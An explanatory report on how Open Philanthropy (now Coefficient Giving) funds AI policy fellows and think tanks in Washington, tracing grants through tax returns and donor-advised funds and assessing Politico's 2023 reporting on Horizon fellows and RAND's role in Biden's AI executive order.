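# Funding disclosure and the reporting on philanthropy-backed AI policy networks

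## Who pays for the fellows and think tanks in question?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaker funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds malaria control, farm animal welfare, housing reform and, since 2015, work on the risks of artificial intelligence. In Washington, it funds think tanks that study AI policy and a fellowship that supplies technical specialists to congressional offices and federal agencies. Since Politico reported on the fellows in October 2023, journalists and critics have described the recipients as a billionaire-backed network that steers American AI policy. The funder and the recipients reply that they are independent and that most of the grants were already public. Assessing that reply requires knowing who pays whom, by what route, and where the public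 could have found this information.

### The donors and their grantmaker

Tuna was a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* when she met Moskovitz, who had recently left Facebook to start the software company Asana. In 2011 they founded Good Ventures, a private foundation, which they say in *Our Story* has given more than $5 billion so far. Moskovitz later became an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

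Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy's employees choose causes, look for organisations worth funding, investigate them and propose what are called recommended grants. Open Philanthropy decides the recipient, amount and purpose, and a legally separate body pays. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* lists the usual payers as Good Ventures, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, and donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. A donor-advised fund is an account inside a sponsoring charity. The donor permanently gives the money to the sponsor and takes the tax deduction. After that, the donor can only advise where the money should go, and the sponsor makes the payment.

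The payer can legally refuse a recommended grant, but it hardly ever does. Coefficient Giving tells grantees that over 99% of its recommendations have been approved, and that it almost always has another way to fund the rest. There is also little separation at the top. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* describes two boards, one for the company that employs the grantmakers and one for the research arm. Tuna chairs both and Moskovitz sits on both. The word "recommended" therefore describes the legal form accurately but is not much of a guide to who decides.

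Other donors have recently become a significant source of funding. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a total of over $1 billion for 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's amount.

The organisation has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of its members prioritise existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, and they consider AI one of the most likely causes. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes Open Philanthropy's founders and early staff as sympathetic to the movement, and quotes the chief executive, Alexander Berger, conceding that its name now carries "a lot of baggage". The funder's call for AI governance proposals,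 as copied on Longterm Wiki, includes human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI systems whose aims differ from ours among the extreme risks that applicants might help to reduce.

### Horizon and its fellows

The fellows come from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that Joan Gass and Remco Zwetsloot founded in 2022. Open Philanthropy backed the fellowship before the institute existed, as Zwetsloot explained in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He had helped launch Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, and had found it risky to hire people who knew the technology but had never worked in policy. Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship for such people, put almost $3 million into the 2022 class, and then made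 grants to launch Horizon as a separate organisation.

A fellow begins with about ten weeks of part-time, mostly remote training in how government works and how to write for policymakers. The fellow then approaches possible hosts, Horizon makes introductions and helps with interviews, and the fellow and host each decide whether to accept the match. The fellow works full time at the host for a year, sometimes two. Horizon pays the salary and benefits, and the host supervises and directs the work. Past hosts include the Senate Commerce Committee, the Departments of State and Commerce, and the Carnegie Endowment, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reprints the current call for applicants.

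For the 2026 cohort Opportunity Desk (2025) gave the stipend as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 towards health care. The 2027 cohort will get $130,000, with $78,000 for juniors and $190,000 or more for a new senior grade. Juniors can go only to think tanks, so under the 2027 terms anyone whom Horizon pays to work in Congress will be on one of the two higher scales. A job advert from January 2026, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), counts more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 for 2026, the largest cohort yet. (Further down, the same advert has "100+", which presumably includes the newcomers.)

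Congress has an obvious use for these people. As late as October 2026, Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, could find no staffer whom a House member employed directly to work only on AI, though Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire one. In an office where AI is just one of the subjects a staffer covers, a specialist paid by an outside organization may have considerable influence. Horizon advertises this as a benefit, and critics worry about it.

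In the same 2023 interview, Zwetsloot responded to the worry by saying that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. fundsforNGOs's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) adds that the institute takes no government or corporate money. All of these claims are Horizon's own account. They also concern whether donors instruct fellows, not how funding affects which specialists are selected. Even a donor that gives no instructions helps decide that Washington gets a few dozen AI and biotechnology specialists rather than, say, labour economists.

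### RAND, CSET and CNAS

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that grew out of an American military project in the 1940s and still earns most of its income from federal agencies. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became RAND's chief executive in 2022.

CSET opened in 2019 as a think tank within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies AI and other new technologies from a national security perspective. Its early research included work by Zwetsloot's team on the AI workforce.

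Open Philanthropy has recommended grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, for its work on AI and security. CNAS also takes money from companies and governments.

These organisations depend on the funder to different degrees. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of one year's tax return, first lists grants of $17.89 million to Georgetown for CSET, $11.84 million to Horizon and $10.5 million to RAND, together about 13% of what the foundation gave that year. RAND's revenue is several hundred million dollars a year, so its grant was a few per cent of its budget. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so its grant would have lasted more than four years at that rate.

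### Where the grants appear

The quickest place to look is the funder's grants database, a public web list that gives the recipient, amount, date and stated purpose of each grant. By default, Coefficient Giving posts basic information about all its grants, along with the rationale, and it tells grantees that a grant becomes public once the money has gone out. A grant therefore appears some time after the decision, when it has been paid and written up. TNW was able to use the list to report the exact size of a grant to the AI safety group Redwood Research, $36,566,000. But the list is voluntary, "by default" allows exceptions, and outsiders cannot tell from it what has been left out.

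Tax returns are compulsory but slow. A private foundation such as Good Ventures files Form 990-PF, which must list every grant. Other charities file Form 990, which lists their larger grants to organisations, but they may keep their own donors' names out of the public copy. Horizon's return therefore does not show who funds it, and a researcher has to search the funders' returns instead. Those are due four and a half months after the tax year ends, and filers can get a six-month extension on request. A grant made in January 2023 could therefore not appear in a return until November 2024.

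Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* brings together what the givers' returns show for 2022 to 2024, a total of $30.1 million:

| Payer | Year | Amount | Purpose on the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | 2023 | $11,837,990 | General support |
| National Philanthropic Trust | 2024 | $7,527,232 | Health |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2022 | $6,451,344 | Education |
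| Vanguard Charitable | 2024 | $3,398,603 | Recipient's exempt purpose |
| Seven others | 2022–2024 | $859,741 | Various |

Donor-advised funds make this record hard to read. The National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation hold accounts for many donors, and their tax returns name the sponsor rather than the donor. For an institute that places AI specialists, the returns list the purpose only as "Health" or "Education". Open Philanthropy uses both sponsors, but the returns don't show whose accounts the money came from. If none of it came on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund supplied about 40% of the recorded total. If all of it did, the share is about 86%. The grants database can narrow this gap because it covers recommendations regardless of which body paid.

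There is an ordinary reason to pay through a sponsor. An American charity generally has to show broad public support to avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, and Coefficient Giving tells grantees that money from its donor-advised funds counts towards that test while money from Good Ventures does not. A funder could therefore use a sponsor without meaning to hide anything, but outside readers would still know just as little about who paid.

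Sites that repackage tax returns add some inconsistencies and errors of their own. GrantExec lists the $11.84 million under 2024 and Grantable lists it under 2023, probably because GrantExec uses the year of filing and Grantable uses the year of the grant. GrantExec also wrongly places Georgetown University in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

A recipient's own list of donors can be quick and specific. Niskanen Center's *Niskanen Funders July 2026 Update* (2026), from a Washington think tank, gives each donor's name, the amount, the start and end dates and the department that gets the money. It includes a $1 million grant from the Quadrivium Foundation that began in January 2026, well over a year before a tax return for 2026 is likely to be available. Such a list can also name the person behind a donor-advised fund, if the recipient knows who it is and the donor agrees. The same list includes $500,000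 from "Anonymous", a donor who opted out of being named and whom the think tank says it has vetted. Practice varies because recipients largely decide for themselves what to disclose. Coefficient Giving's guidance on published research lets grantees choose whether to credit it as a funder.

### One dollar from Good Ventures to a Senate office

Open Philanthropy's staff investigated Horizon and recommended the $11.84 million grant, which Good Ventures paid. The grant was general support, not tied to any particular project, so Horizon could pool it with gifts from other donors, including the Maurice Amado Foundation and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. Horizon uses such funds to select and train a fellow, help the fellow find a Senate office, and pay the fellow's salary there. The office assigns the work. Because the money is pooled, nobody can show that Moskovitz and Tuna's money pays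 a particular fellow, but they supply a large share of the funds that pay all the fellows.

Horizon also passes money on to other nonprofits. Cause IQ lists grants of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to the TechCongress Foundation, among others, and describes both as "Fellowship Grant". If a grant like this supports someone working in Congress, the money has gone from the foundation that funded Horizon through two nonprofits to reach that person.

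Good Ventures' tax return lists its funding for Horizon, and Horizon's lists its funding for the other nonprofits, but neither organization has to report on its return which congressional office a fellow joined. Horizon names its fellows and their placements on its website, so readers have to match the placements to the funding themselves.

### The size of the AI budget in 2026

Coefficient Giving's AI giving increased dramatically in 2026, although Berger's annual letter had warned in March that it might not. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from around September by the organisation's president, Emily Oehlsen, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected for 2026. Commitments in August alone came to $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

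These sums cover technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (drawing people and organisations into the field), and Oehlsen does not say how much goes to policy work in Washington. The biggest item she names is $160 million for research at Resolution, a new organisation that works on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. TNW reports that Berger expects to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026. Oehlsen's figures are hard to reconcile with that total, because about half of it is for global health charities and more than $150 million is for biosecurity. Multi-year commitments probably explain the difference. Redwood's latest grant covers two years, and Epoch AI's covers three.

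Thirty-five fellows on the full 2026 stipend, including health support, would cost about $4.5 million a year, less than half a per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

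## What did Politico report about fellows in Congress, and how was it answered?

In the autumn of 2023, the Senate was deciding whether and how to regulate AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had started holding closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, where technology executives and researchers briefed senators. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were his main lieutenants on AI legislation. On 13 October, the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that each of the three had a Horizon fellow in his office.

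Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy funded more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and presented them as part of a larger network that wanted Washington to focus on the long-term dangers of AI. The headline is much stronger than the reporting under it. Bordelon established where the fellows worked but found out much less about what they did there, which several of the critics' charges depend on.

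### The placements

| Office | Fellow's field | What the office told Bordelon |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | The senator decides policy, and the fellow always works under senior aides |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI | No reply to several requests |
| Sen. Todd Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | The fellow has "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and mostly supports Young's seat on a national biotechnology commission |
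| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI; came directly from OpenAI | The senator makes his own decisions; no answer on whether the fellow worked on his AI licensing plan |
| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's priorities, which include innovation and competitiveness |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on chip manufacturing and research, and now has a permanent job there |

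Current and former fellows were also at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, though Bordelon gave no account of their work.

Bordelon wrote that fellows on Capitol Hill "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills", and offered two pieces of evidence. Photographs from the September forum showed at least two fellows in the room, from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices, and an Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members" among a fellow's activities. That page was the call for the first class of fellows, with a deadline in September 2021, so it dates from before any fellow had started work. It also listed research, preparing for hearings and building coalitions, which is more or less what any congressional policy aide does. The article doesn't identify a bill, or a clause of one, that a fellow wrote.

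The offices' answers don't rule it out either, because nearly all junior staff work under senior aides and many still write first drafts. Blumenthal's office could have settled the most interesting case but chose not to.

### Present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who attended the September forum, told Bordelon that the network's fixation on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Raji feared that lawmakers preoccupied with extinction would neglect the bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy problems of systems already in use.

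Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, did not think lawmakers would worry about both sets of risks. He said that Congress has a very short attention span for technology, and that people in the field sense they will get "one shot" before it moves on. If he is right, time spent on one set of risks leaves less for the other. Separately, he called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely they were and on what basis anyone claimed to know. If the catastrophic risks are real and large, they may deserve most of Congress's limited attention.

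Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the organisation funds many AI policy grantees who don't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said that the fellows hold diverse views on existential risk and that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in it. In his interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy that November, he said that fellows were working on equity audits of AI tools, technology infrastructure in Africa and Russian biotechnology research, and that one had helped run the federal programme that sent out free Covid tests and masks. Raji wanted more work like the audits. But Zwetsloot picked these examples, and neither he nor the critics counted how many fellows worked on each subject.

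Bordelon found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that seems to contradict the claim about screening. Among the applicants the fellowship would consider, it listed people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also stated that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call was similarly for people with an interest, experience or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society, and applicants had to submit a statement of motivation.

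The denial can be literally true, because someone can be interested in long-term effects without believing in catastrophe. But someone who thinks long-term AI risk is science fiction would probably have read that call and applied elsewhere. A programme can end up with a skewed group of applicants without rejecting anyone for their opinions. Bordelon found that the language about shared interests was absent from Horizon's own page by October 2023.

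The other side had also begun to organise. In late September, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other civil society groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this alliance was outmatched in money and coordination.

### Licensing

Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Raji thought that experts backed by Open Philanthropy could help push such a scheme through, and that only a few companies would be able to comply. Two of those would be OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had financial and personal links to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy.

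Levine argued that the rules would have the opposite effect. They would apply to frontier models, the most capable systems, so the costs would fall on companies that already have vast resources. Start-ups and independent researchers build less dangerous systems and would not need a licence. Bordelon wrote that many AI experts dispute this and cited Venkatasubramanian, who said that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage.

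Levine and Venkatasubramanian seem to have different start-ups in mind. As Levine says, a company that stays below the licensing threshold avoids the cost, but one that wants to cross it and compete with OpenAI must first get a licence, a process that favours incumbents. Which effect is larger depends on how high the threshold is and how hard the licence is to get, and neither man discussed these.

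The two companies also disagreed publicly about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had tweeted in June that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". This makes it harder to see licensing as a scheme both companies wanted for their own protection, though a company can benefit from a rule it didn't ask for.

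Some Open Philanthropy grantees did support licensing. An Open Philanthropy grant supported work by Paul Scharre of CNAS in 2020, and he later advocated licensing, as did senior people at RAND. But they worked at think tanks, not in congressional offices. The article's only link between the congressional fellows and licensing is that one fellow worked in Blumenthal's office.

### Conflict of interest

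Tim Stretton directs the congressional oversight initiative at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft legislation or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers could conceivably gain. He thought the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and that this was a conflict of interest.

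Levine called it "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees had financial motives. Moskovitz promised that any returns from his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. Both answers concern money, but Stretton's standard also covers policy interests, which Open Philanthropy had. In its 2021 call, it described managing the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology as one of its top priorities and said that American policy would shape both technologies. By Stretton's standard, an AI fellow it funds has a conflict of interest even if nobody involved profits.

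Zwetsloot replied more directly. He told Bordelon that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices. So the funder has policy goals, but the organisation it funds says it has none. This answer will not satisfy someone who thinks the funding itself creates a conflict, though it probably will satisfy someone who cares about who instructs the fellows.

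Stretton's description of the fellows as industry staffers fits Blumenthal's fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, but Bordelon reported nothing similar about the others. The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Zwetsloot about this "revolving door". He answered that people who have worked at a big AI company don't necessarily support it, and that some former employees are quite critical because of what they saw. (He had himself worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months.)

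Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out that other groups also pay for congressional technology fellows, and named TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Seven weeks later, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that AAAS had just placed six AI fellows in Senate offices, including those of Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35% of the money for the fellowships. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed them to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July. Horizon contributed $150,000, which Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds". AAAS said that the companies had no say in choosing the fellows or their offices.

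Stretton objected to the AAAS programme as well, so he was not holding effective altruists to a special standard. He said most people would be concerned if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee. Levine and Zwetsloot's comparison shows that outside money for fellows was routine, since AAAS alone placed more than 270 scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies that year, but it doesn't show that the practice is harmless. The AAAS programme arguably looked worse, because companies selling AI had paid for part of it directly.

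The comparison with TechCongress is also awkward for Horizon because the two programs recruit differently. TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that the program takes no corporate money, avoids fellowships on specific technologies and treats it as a "red flag" when an applicant wants to work only on AI. Horizon recruits mainly for AI and biotechnology.

Hardly anyone in either article thought outside fellows were the best arrangement. Moore said two-thirds of his fellows would like to stay in Congress, but just under a third are able to. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, said fellows usually leave within a year or two, so lawmakers never build expertise of their own. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office had an AAAS fellow, wanted more money for permanent staff so that offices would need fewer fellows. Zwetsloot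 had said in October that he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

### Horizon as an intermediary

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to paying the fellows through Horizon. He told Bordelon that this suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the leading AI companies. He compared it to a hypothetical case in which the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, used a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," he said.

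Levine answered by stressing how separate the two organisations were. Horizon's people had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy when they started the fellowship, and did so until they could set up a legal entity and pay salaries themselves. Even in that period, he said, Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship because he had never run a nonprofit, and that the plan had always been for the fellowship to become independent, with several funders.

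The early documents suggest that Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have deliberately tried to hide its role. The first class was called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, and Open Philanthropy listed its grant of $2,869,940 under that title.

The same documents are harder to reconcile with Levine's account. Open Philanthropy wrote its 2021 call in the first person plural throughout, saying that "we" would introduce applicants to hiring managers and that outside advisers would help "us" to evaluate applications. Open Philanthropy would pay some fellows directly, and fellows needed its agreement to extend beyond the first term. Levine's statement can still be accurate if the consultants did all the selecting, training and matching in Open Philanthropy's name. But an applicant in 2021 would reasonably have thought that Open Philanthropy was running the programme.

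Skaggs also has a point that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Once the fellowship moved to Horizon, its title no longer named the funder, and a senator's constituent who came across a "Horizon fellow" would have to look up who paid. Levine stressed the separation to show that Open Philanthropy does not control the fellows, but the separation also makes Open Philanthropy harder to see, so it doesn't really answer Skaggs's complaint. Figures would have been a better reply, and Bordelon asked both men for them.

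Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant. He said the number was "in flux" and would depend on how many fellows and hosts chose to extend for another year. Those extensions could change the final total, but they don't explain why he couldn't give the amount spent so far. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what portion of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. In November, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, again without giving a share, that Open Philanthropy's launch grants had given Horizon "some runway" and that it now had to raise money from a wide range of sources.

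The tax returns that Grantable compiles give a rough estimate of how much of Horizon's funding Open Philanthropy recommended. Good Ventures gave $11.84 million in 2023, a little under two-thirds of all recorded gifts to Horizon for 2022 and 2023. Nearly all the rest came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If Open Philanthropy recommended those gifts too, its share was close to 100%. The returns don't give the month of payment, so some of the 2023 money may have arrived after Bordelon asked. Even so, the accurate answer in October 2023 was probably that most of Horizon's funding came on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

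### Reactions among effective altruists

A few effective altruists discussed the article online soon after it appeared. Some thought Bordelon had applied a much lower standard to the critics than to the defence. They noted that the article answered Levine's argument about licensing with a flat statement that experts disagreed, and gave hardly any reasoning. They were also annoyed that Venkatasubramanian could ask what the catastrophic claims were based on as if nobody had tried to answer, when people in the movement had written about it at length.

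Others conceded quite a lot. One commenter thought that the investments, the board seat and the marriage linking Open Philanthropy to Anthropic were a fair subject for criticism, and that people who trusted the funder less were not arguing in bad faith. The same person guessed, with about 70% confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky in a proper comparison with how other industries and foundations court Congress, though nobody in the discussion had made that comparison. Another commenter said that the movement's writing on AI was for insiders who already accepted the premises, and offered arguments where critics could fairly ask for data. People within the movement who want stricter limits on AI also complained that its institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause in AI development for fear of losing influence with the AI companies. Their complaint is close to the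 critics' suspicion about ties to the labs.

### Later retellings

The story lost detail as other journalists repeated it. Four days after the article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a *Fortune* newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The word "covertly" was Lazzaro's; Bordelon had written of a "little-known" institute and quoted critics who thought the arrangement was hidden. The newsletter left out Horizon and every reply from Levine and Zwetsloot, then discussed the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. A reader could easily have taken the fellows for part of the technology lobby.

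A week after Bordelon's article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), on the news site Semafor, covered new policy groups with links to effective altruism. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was paying for it himself. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance, and had already met two dozen lawmakers. Matsakis could trace the money to a named outside funder only for the group linked to Open Philanthropy.

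Two years later, on 6 November 2025, the conservative Washington Examiner published Robert Schmad's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which takes a fair amount of its material from Bordelon. Schmad reused Stretton's remark about the AI industry inserting its staffers, without mentioning that it was two years old, and contrasted it with Zwetsloot's 2023 line about not pursuing particular policy goals. Both articles also cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for the fellowships.

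Schmad's new material is mostly about export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Profiles of two former fellows on Horizon's own website mention these controls. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls". The other had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. This is better evidence than Bordelon's because it describes what particular fellows did, and one fellow's work favoured a policy popular in the funder's movement.

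Schmad also reported the amount of Good Ventures' 2023 grant to Horizon, which was not yet available in a tax return when Bordelon was writing. Schmad's count of the congressional placements showed nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes it hard to describe the fellowship as partisan. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. A source close to Horizon told Schmad that the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI and the apocalyptic arguments for it. Horizon said in a statement that its donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". In the statement as the Washington Examiner printed it, Horizon still did not say how much of the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

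Schmad's most prominent example is Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also written letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. Banks's office did not reply when Schmad asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Schmad acknowledges that national security hawks want export controls for their own reasons, so Banks may well have introduced the same bill without a fellow.

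## What did the reporting on RAND and President Biden's AI order add?

Bordelon's October article on congressional fellows did not identify any clause that a fellow had written. Bordelon came much closer in mid-December 2023, reporting in Politico that RAND staff had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million earlier that year. Both facts are well supported, but it is much harder to establish whether the money affected the order's wording.

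### RAND's part in the order

Section 4 of the order contained its main demands on companies building powerful AI. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training runs and the results of their safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, according to *The AI Executive Order*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents make demands of industry for national defence.

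Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, later set out Politico's findings in a letter to RAND, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024). RAND's senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on Section 4 in particular. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had acknowledged the help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson described the help more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts can be true, since recommendations can take the form of draft text.

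RAND's public testimony makes the story easy to believe. On 19 April 2023, Matheny urged a Senate subcommittee to have companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models under the Defense Production Act (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In June, he proposed that companies report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) (*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The order used the same law and, for most models, the same number (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). Other people may have suggested the number too, but this overlap, together with the written drafts, is good evidence that RAND affected the order.

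Cruz went further and wrote that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's September testimony to the Senate, which is an exaggeration. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Alstott recommended independent assessments of the most powerful models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, and suggested holding back unsafe models until their developers fixed them. The order had companies report their own test results and gave the government no power to block a release. Alstott also wanted identity checks on anyone training a very large model, whereas the order's record-keeping rules for cloud providers applied to foreign customers. RAND's staff got much of the reporting they had asked for, but not the measures that resembled licensing.

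Bordelon had also obtained a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Schreckinger interviewed Bordelon about it in the Politico newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023). Employees at the meeting had raised concerns about RAND's work on AI, and some staff worried that, since taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy. Their concern deserves some weight because they could see how RAND chose its projects. But it is weaker evidence than an example of an altered finding, and it is unclear how many of RAND's researchers (nearly 2,000 a few years earlier) shared it.

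Think tanks exist partly to suggest policies to governments, and Schreckinger asked what was wrong with RAND doing so. Bordelon replied that Matheny and Alstott's move from the White House to a think tank wasn't necessarily uncommon, and that the bigger issue was their links to an ideological movement associated with the top AI companies. An unnamed AI researcher objected to RAND's role itself, in comments to Politico that Liberty Nation reprinted. The researcher said RAND had become an "influence operation" by acting as the "initial recommender for key provisions" instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities. That description would also fit many other Washington think tanks.

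As with the October article, later coverage made the original claim stronger. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) described RAND as "drafting the final documents", which goes further than saying it supplied drafts.

### Gifts at Matheny's discretion

Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND in 2023, made in April, was $5.5 million "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion", according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Most of the later gifts also let Matheny choose the projects. He used the April money to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security. The October gift, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, also went to RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study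 of China, neither of which is an obvious way to spread warnings about extinction.

These terms make it less likely that Open Philanthropy was paying for a particular conclusion, because it had not commissioned a particular study. They also make the choice of Matheny very important. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security", and it filed the gift under potential risks from advanced AI. It knew his priorities and could reasonably expect that, without being told to, he would spend much of the money on things it cared about.

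| Date | Gift to RAND | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2023 | | Matheny warns the House intelligence committee about AI and synthetic biology |
| 8 March 2023 | | Matheny suggests that the government consider regulating AI and tracking AI hardware |
| April 2023 | $5.5 million for training and research | On 19 April Matheny proposes compulsory reporting and Alstott emails a licensing proposal |
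| May 2023 | $10 million for biosecurity | |
| 22 June 2023 | | Matheny proposes the 10²⁶ threshold |
| 19 September 2023 | | Alstott makes six recommendations to the Senate |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million for several initiatives | Biden signs the order on 30 October |
| December 2023 | | House members write to NIST; Politico reports on RAND and the order |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million for training and research | |
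| 2024, probably July | $5 million | Cruz writes to Matheny on 13 September |
| After July 2024 | $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center | |
| January 2025 | | President Trump rescinds the order |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million for several initiatives | |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years for testing AI systems | |

The May figure comes from Politico. Open Philanthropy later listed the biosecurity gift at $14 million, perhaps because it had since given more. The September 2025 gift is of a different kind. Its description, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, assigns the money to a project called Canary, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and does not mention Matheny's discretion.

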